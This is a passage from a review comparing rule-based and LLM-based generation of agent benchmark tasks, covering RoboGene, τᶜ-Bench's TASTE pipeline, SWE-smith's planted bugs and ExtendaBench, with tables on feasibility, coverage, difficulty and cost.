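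In *HeroBench*, Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues (2025) use rules to build much longer tasks, set in a fantasy game. The generator picks a monster and searches for a set of equipment that can defeat it and in which every piece is necessary. It then withholds some pieces and follows the game's recipes back to the raw materials the player must gather. The easiest tasks take an average of 40 actions, and the hardest standard tasks take 663. A variant in which the player must also gain skills takes 937.

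All of these tasks have a depth of 1. The model receives a full description of the game world and must write its entire plan as a program, with no feedback. The tasks also require less work than their action counts suggest, since a two-line loop can gather 200 pieces of ore.

They were still hard for 2025 models. OpenAI's o3 solved 61% of the standard tasks but only one of the 20 hardest, while Grok 4 solved 16 of those 20. More than half of GPT-5's failures involved choosing the wrong equipment, a choice that requires calculation and search. Depth is therefore only one of several sources of difficulty, and shallow tasks can still demand careful planning.

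Rules can also produce depth. The test task with encrypted steps makes the agent take a new turn at every step, and a short program could extend it to any length. However, decrypting one line after another has little in common with the jobs people give to agents. The depth in Huang and colleagues' tasks comes from the quirks of real software, which a rule-based generator can use only if someone has already found and coded them.

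## The two methods compared directly

Rule-generated and LLM-written benchmarks usually also differ in their environments, tested agents and grading, so a gap between their scores is poor evidence about either method. Four studies allow a closer comparison, though each holds different things constant. They cover robotics, customer service, software engineering and simulated homes.

### Robot tasks from one shared library

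*RoboGene* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) compares five methods that each produced 900 tasks, with 300 each for one-armed, two-armed and mobile robots. All five methods used the same task space of 8 settings, 1,137 objects and 118 skills. People operating real robots by remote control tried each task five times, and the feasibility score is the average success rate. Human graders and Claude Opus 5 separately judged whether each task made sense in its setting. The last two columns give the share of listed objects and skills that appear in at least one task.

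| Method | Feasible | Makes sense | Objects used | Skills used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 48% | 40% | 21% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 76% | 31% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 67% | 22% | 25% |
| People | 95% | 96% | 36% | 18% |
| RoboGene | 99% | 99% | 63% | 92% |

GPT-4o and Gemini received the full lists in their prompts and wrote tasks without any feedback. RoboGene also uses GPT-4o by default, but a program first picks the least-used setting and some rarely used objects and skills that suit it. Three LLM reviewers then criticize the draft, and a memory supplies lessons from earlier failures. Operators couldn't get a two-armed robot to write the number "2", because they stood facing it and their controls were mirrored. When the system later drafted a task about drawing an arrow, it retrieved that lesson and changed the task to wiping the whiteboard.

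The 99% depends partly on human work. In the published algorithm, a task enters the dataset only after a person verifies it, whereas the GPT-4o and Gemini tasks went into the trials unfiltered. The memory also consists of human feedback, and without it feasibility fell to 85%. Removing the LLM reviewers barely affected feasibility, which was still 97%, but cut the share of tasks that made sense from 99% to 77%.

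The plain LLMs often named objects that weren't on the lists: 62 of the 415 different object names in GPT-4o's tasks (14.9%) and 268 of 515 in Gemini's (52.0%). The researchers found these by matching text, so the counts may include listed objects that the LLMs called by other names. That may partly explain why operators succeeded in 68% of trials with Gemini's tasks although more than half of its object names weren't on the list.

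A program that draws from a list can't invent objects and doesn't favor any one setting, whereas nearly 90% of GPT-4o's tasks took place in homes, kitchens and offices. The rule-based method used 57 skills, almost twice as many as GPT-4o (30) or Gemini (29), though it used fewer objects than GPT-4o. RoboGene's wide coverage also depends heavily on a rule that favors rarely used items. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, object coverage fell from 63% to 45% and skill coverage from 92% to 50%.

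### A weak rule-based baseline

According to the appendix of *RoboGene*, the rule-based method loops through alphabetized lists of settings, objects and skills and combines one of each into a task. It doesn't check whether the skill suits the object, so the output includes tasks such as "cooking a wrench". Most tasks have a single step.

In the main text, however, Zhang and colleagues call the same baseline balanced sampling, which is a different procedure. The coverage figures don't fit a plain loop either. The lists allow more than a million combinations, and a loop that tries every skill before moving to the next object would have reached only about eight objects after 900 tasks. The program used 244 objects, so it's unclear how it chose them.

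Either version is far weaker than the generators of τ²-bench and Language Rearrangement, which check that their tasks can be solved. Even a static check of which objects permit which actions would have removed the wrench. *AgentLTL* (2026) tests whether agents follow arithmetic procedures. Its generator carries out each procedure to get the expected answer and the list of tool calls, so every task it produces has a working solution. The 48% is best read as the feasibility of unfiltered combinations, not of rule-based tasks in general.

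Another result in the paper suggests that bad combinations of objects and skills caused most of the failures. When an LLM wrote tasks from randomly sampled objects and skills, only 51% of the trials succeeded, barely more than with rule-based tasks. When GPT-4o could choose the objects and skills itself, 75% succeeded. The LLM's advantage in this study seems to come more from choosing objects and skills that go together than from writing the task.

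The tasks were also meant for collecting training data, not for a benchmark. Human operators judged success, so the study provides no evidence about automatic verifiers, and it didn't measure how difficult each method's tasks are for an agent. Zhang and colleagues trained robot policies on demonstrations of the tasks and tested them on new tasks under changed conditions. Policies trained on RoboGene's tasks succeeded 40.2% of the time, compared with 15.8% to 19.0% for policies trained on the tasks from people and the plain LLMs. The experiment didn't include the rule-based tasks.

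### From tool calls to a task

Keren and colleagues built τᶜ-Bench as a harder counterpart to τ²-bench, with the same three domains and the same tools and number of tasks in each. Their method, TASTE, starts from the solution and works back to the request.

In the first stage, a small statistical model learns which tools plausibly follow one another. It looks at the previous two calls, c, and keeps two sets of counts: one from sequences that an LLM judged plausible, and one from sequences that the LLM judged implausible. The chance that it picks tool t next is roughly proportional to this ratio:

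S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)

S⁺ is how often t follows c in plausible sequences, and S⁻ is how often it does so in implausible ones. Suppose the last two calls looked up a booking and canceled it. If "send certificate" comes next in 40% of plausible sequences and 10% of implausible ones, its ratio is 4. If "update flights" comes next in 5% and 50%, its ratio is 0.1, because changing a canceled booking makes no sense. The model would then be 40 times as likely to pick the certificate. (The full formula also smooths the counts and raises the ratio to a power that falls during training.)

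The model samples a sequence, the LLM judges it, and the verdict updates the counts. After 3,000 rounds, the LLM accepted 86.7% of the model's airline sequences, compared with 6.7% of sequences made of random tools. Acceptance means only that the LLM judged that a realistic request could lead to the sequence.

The second stage draws 2,000 sequences of up to 15 calls and groups similar ones. Replacing a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights counts as a difference of 0.33, while replacing a search with a booking counts as a full difference of 1. The program forms one group for each task the benchmark needs and takes the most central sequence from each group, so an unusual sequence is unlikely to become a task.

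In the third stage, an LLM invents a customer and a request that would require those calls, then writes the database records. A program checks that every call has its arguments, that the records exist and have the right format, and that the reference calls run. An LLM compares the task with the company's policy. Finally, a solver agent attempts the task, with the reference calls given as hints in shuffled order and about 30% of each call's arguments hidden. Because of the hints, a pass mainly shows that the target state is reachable.

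Keren and colleagues tested the solver's reliability on τ²-bench tasks that an earlier audit had either left alone (valid) or substantially corrected (faulty). The solver rejected about a quarter of the valid airline tasks and a sixth of the valid retail tasks. It passed none of the 8 faulty airline tasks, but the reported rates imply that it passed 2 of the 9 faulty retail tasks.

Keren and colleagues conclude that any task that passes is "almost certainly valid". Whether that is true depends on what share of the tasks that reach the solver are faulty. In the retail test, only about one task in ten was faulty. If half of the LLM's drafts were faulty and the solver's pass rates stayed the same, about 21% of the tasks that passed would be faulty.

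The last step makes the task harder without changing the reference calls. An LLM rewrites the customer to be vaguer or less cooperative and adds decoy records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. In the base version of one airline task, the customer provides both reservation numbers and requests each step in order. In the harder version, the customer won't provide the numbers, has a second booking on a similar route, wants to pay with a card that isn't on file, and claims a higher membership level than the account shows. If the harder version keeps failing its checks, the pipeline tries a milder one, and if that fails too, it keeps the base version. The benchmark cost $725, or about $2.60 per task.

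### τ²-bench and τᶜ-Bench by domain

Keren and colleagues ran the same agents on both benchmarks, using a corrected version of the original tasks. The success rates below are averages over 11 pairings of an agent with a model playing the customer, calculated from their results. A distinct sequence is an order of tool calls that no other reference solution shares.

| Domain | Who made the original tasks | Average success | Calls in the reference solution | Distinct sequences |
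|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | People | from 59% to 36% | from 2.8 to 11.4 | from 30 to 50 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | People | from 69% to 48% | from 4.8 to 10.7 | from 75 to 114 |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | A rule-based generator | from 60% to 47% | from 4.5 to 6.5 | from 94 to 114 |

Only the telecom row compares rule-based tasks with LLM-written ones, and its success rate fell the least. The rule-based tasks already had more varied sequences than the others, with 94 distinct sequences among 114 tasks.

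The gap in coverage is larger for shorter stretches of a solution. The original telecom reference solutions contained 57 different pairs of consecutive calls, and the new ones contain 279. But this measure counts "turn off airplane mode, then reseat the SIM card" and the reverse order as different pairs, even when either order would work. The telecom generator joins its repairs in a fixed way, so it scores low on a kind of variety that may not matter to an agent. TASTE also selects tasks for having different sequences, so its high score on such measures partly reflects that selection. The 114 original tasks are a sample from 2,285, and a sample chosen for variety would probably have scored higher.

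Much of TASTE's variety comes from the statistical model rather than from an LLM. When Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna to write 100 airline sequences directly, 56 were distinct, compared with 68 of 100 from the statistical model at the same lengths. However, GPT-6 Luna used the individual tools slightly more evenly. Nobody checked whether either set was plausible, so the comparison covers only variety.

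The success rates are also low for reasons unrelated to the tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 55% and 62% on the original telecom tasks in this study, while OpenAI reported 98.7%. Keren and colleagues used each vendor's default reasoning settings, which may account for much of the difference. The results therefore don't show how hard τᶜ-Bench is for the best agents.

### Longer solutions or harder customers

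The new tasks have longer and more varied solutions than the old ones, as well as vaguer customers and decoy records. To measure the effect of the last two changes, Keren and colleagues compared base tasks with their harder versions in the airline and retail domains. With the model they chose for the final benchmark, the harder versions lowered two agents' success by 36% to 55% relative to the base tasks.

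That is at least as large as the average drop from the original benchmark to the new one, which was 39% for airline and 31% for retail. So the longer solutions probably added little difficulty by themselves, which makes sense because a base task lists every step for the customer to request.

An extension to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, points the same way:

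| Agent | Original tasks | New base tasks | Hardened tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7% | 84.0% | 54.0% |

The base tasks, which already had new sequences, were no harder than the originals for three of the four agents and only slightly harder for Claude. Almost all the added difficulty came from the hardening step. These results come from single runs on 24 original and 50 new tasks. The pipeline also hardened the tasks against Claude and Gemini, which may exaggerate the drops in their scores.

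In τᶜ-Bench, agents scored 13 to 20 percentage points lower on tasks with long solutions than on tasks with short ones. However, the hardening step looks for ways to confuse the agent at each action that changes a record, so longer tasks offer more opportunities. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of confusion.

Keren and colleagues report no such test for telecom, so it is unclear how much of telecom's 13-point drop comes from the new sequences. A fair comparison of rule-based and LLM-written tasks would add the same difficult customers and decoys to the original telecom tasks.

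The researchers manually checked the validity of only the 15 tasks that no agent solved (one in airline, seven in retail and seven in telecom) and judged all 15 valid. Checking these tasks is useful because unsolved tasks are the most likely to be impossible. However, they are not a random sample, and checking them can't reveal tasks whose verifier accepts a wrong result, since at least one agent would have been marked as solving those.

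### Bugs from a program and bugs from a model

Software engineering provides the cleanest comparison of the four. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, planted bugs in 128 Python projects to create training tasks in which an agent reads a bug report and repairs the code. They made bugs in individual functions and classes in three ways:

- A program makes changes from a fixed list of 13, such as swapping the two branches of an if-else statement, deleting a loop or adding 1 to a constant.
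- An LLM receives working code and inserts a bug.
- An LLM receives a function's name, inputs and description, and writes the function again from scratch. The prompt doesn't ask for a bug, so any bug is an honest mistake.

They also had an LLM undo real changes from a project's history, and had a program merge several accepted bugs into one task.

Every bug, regardless of method, had to break at least one of the project's tests that had passed before. An LLM wrote the bug reports for all the methods. Every accepted task has a known solution, because restoring the original code fixes the bug. The set of projects varied slightly between methods, since some methods suited only part of the 128.

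| How the bug arises | Candidates accepted | Model fees per accepted bug | Rated difficulty | Solved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program changes the code | 40.2% | 0¢ | 3.6 | 74.5% |
| An LLM inserts a bug | 56.0% | 0.7¢ | 3.3 | 60.5% or 80.2% |
| An LLM rewrites the function | 35.0% | 11.2¢ | 5.3 | 50.7% |
| An LLM undoes a real change | 33.8% | 16.4¢ | 4.9 | 55.7% |
| A program merges accepted bugs | 96.9% | 0¢, plus the cost of the parts | 5.7 | No figure |

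The fees are the reported cost per candidate divided by the acceptance rate. A model trained on human ratings scored difficulty by estimating how long each repair would take, with 1 meaning less than 15 minutes, 5 up to an hour and 9 longer. Its scores matched the human ratings 75% of the time.

One row has two success rates because the paper gives both 605 and 802 solved tasks out of 1,000. The higher figure is more plausible. With it, the four methods rank in the same order by success rate as by difficulty rating.

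Using an LLM didn't by itself make the bugs harder. When Yang and colleagues asked an LLM to insert a bug, it produced the easiest tasks of all, slightly easier than those from the fixed program. In spot checks, most were simple variable mix-ups, even though the prompt suggested many other kinds of bug. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes more generally that the variety of prompted bugs depends on the LLM's existing knowledge of how to make them. Its own method trains a model on real fixes instead.

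The bugs that an LLM introduced by accident while rewriting functions were much harder, perhaps because they resemble a programmer's mistakes. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, so this method may eventually yield few bugs. The merged bugs were rated the most difficult. Merging is rule-based, although some of the merged bugs came from an LLM.

A low acceptance rate matters little for the program because each candidate takes only the time needed to run the tests. The rate varies widely by type of change. Swapping the branches of an if-else statement broke a test 49% of the time, while shuffling the order of the functions in a class did so 2% of the time, since that order rarely matters in Python.

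The rule-made bugs were about as useful for training as the rewrites. A small model solved 8.6% of SWE-bench Verified when trained on solutions to the rule-made bugs, 8.8% with the rewrites and 5.7% with the inserted bugs, with margins of about 1.5 to 1.8 points.

Yang and colleagues also compared template-written and LLM-written instructions for the same 600 bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 259 of the tasks when a fixed template described the bug, and either 319 or 328 when an LLM wrote the report. (Two of the paper's tables swap the results for the LLM-written and original human reports.) The templates probably made the tasks harder in an unhelpful way, since some mention only that tests are failing and one gives no details at all. Solutions to the template-written tasks were also more uniform, with 31% fewer distinct actions than solutions to the LLM-written ones.

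None of these bugs is ready to use in a benchmark. Yang and colleagues point out that the failing tests remain visible to the agent and that nobody checked the bug reports for missing information or leaked solutions. A wrong repair could also pass the tests, as happens in SWE-bench Verified.

### Two methods in two simulators

*Structured Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Long-Horizon Task Planning* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced ExtendaBench, which has 1,509 household tasks across two simulators. GPT-4o wrote the 605 VirtualHome tasks and a plan for each. GPT-4o then criticized them using a second prompt, the simulator ran the revised plans, and people reviewed the results. The 904 Habitat 2.0 tasks come from templates filled with objects from a random scene.

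The LLM-written tasks were set in VirtualHome and the template tasks in Habitat, so the simulator changed along with the method. A small vision-language model solved 12.0% of the test tasks in VirtualHome and 10.5% in Habitat. The difference of 1.5 points combines the effects of the method and the simulator, and the data can't separate them. If Habitat's images and actions lowered every score by 10 points, for example, the same results would mean that the template tasks were 8.5 points easier. Separating the effects would require testing both methods in at least one of the simulators.

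The template-based tasks aren't purely rule-based either. Liang and colleagues call the templates predefined, but later explain that GPT-4o proposed them and reworded the finished instructions, for example by changing "apple" to "red round fruit". A program may have only filled the slots.

ExtendaBench is another exception to the convention of generating short tasks by rule and long tasks with a model. About 34% of its template tasks need more than 30 actions, compared with 17% of the tasks that GPT-4o wrote from scratch. The small model solved none of the long tasks in either simulator, so the scores don't show whether the template tasks or the GPT-4o tasks are harder.

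### Which properties the studies compare

None of the four studies ran a generator twice to see whether it produced the same tasks. The rule-based generator in *AgentLTL* identifies each task by its template, seed and difficulty level, so anyone with the code can rebuild that task.

There is also little direct evidence about how well each method controls difficulty. *Agentick* (2026), a set of 37 kinds of procedurally generated tasks such as key-and-door puzzles, shows that rules can control it. Its generator changes several settings together, such as grid size and the number of obstacles. The average success rate of four agents fell from 55% at the easiest level to 33%, 22% and 17% at the next three. *Agentick* has no LLM-written tasks for comparison.

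In the table, "none" marks a property on which the study provides no evidence about rules versus LLMs.

| Property | RoboGene | TASTE, telecom only | SWE-smith | ExtendaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Unfiltered rules 48%, plain LLMs 68–75%, checked LLM pipeline 99% | None | Every accepted bug has a known repair, whichever method made it | None |
| Coverage | Skills: rules 48%, plain LLMs 25%, checked pipeline 92%. Objects: 21%, 22–31% and 63% | Distinct sequences: rules 94 of 114, TASTE 114 of 114 | None beyond spot checks | None |
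| Difficulty | None | Success: rules 60%, TASTE 47%, but TASTE also has harder customers and decoys | Rating: rules 3.6, LLM-inserted bugs 3.3, LLM rewrites 5.3 | None, because the simulator changes too |
| Cost | None for rules; about 2.7 minutes of human time per task for the checked pipeline | None for rules; about $2.60 per task for TASTE | Fees per accepted bug: rules 0¢, LLM-inserted bugs 0.7¢, LLM rewrites 11.2¢ | None |
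| Reproducibility | None | None | None | None |
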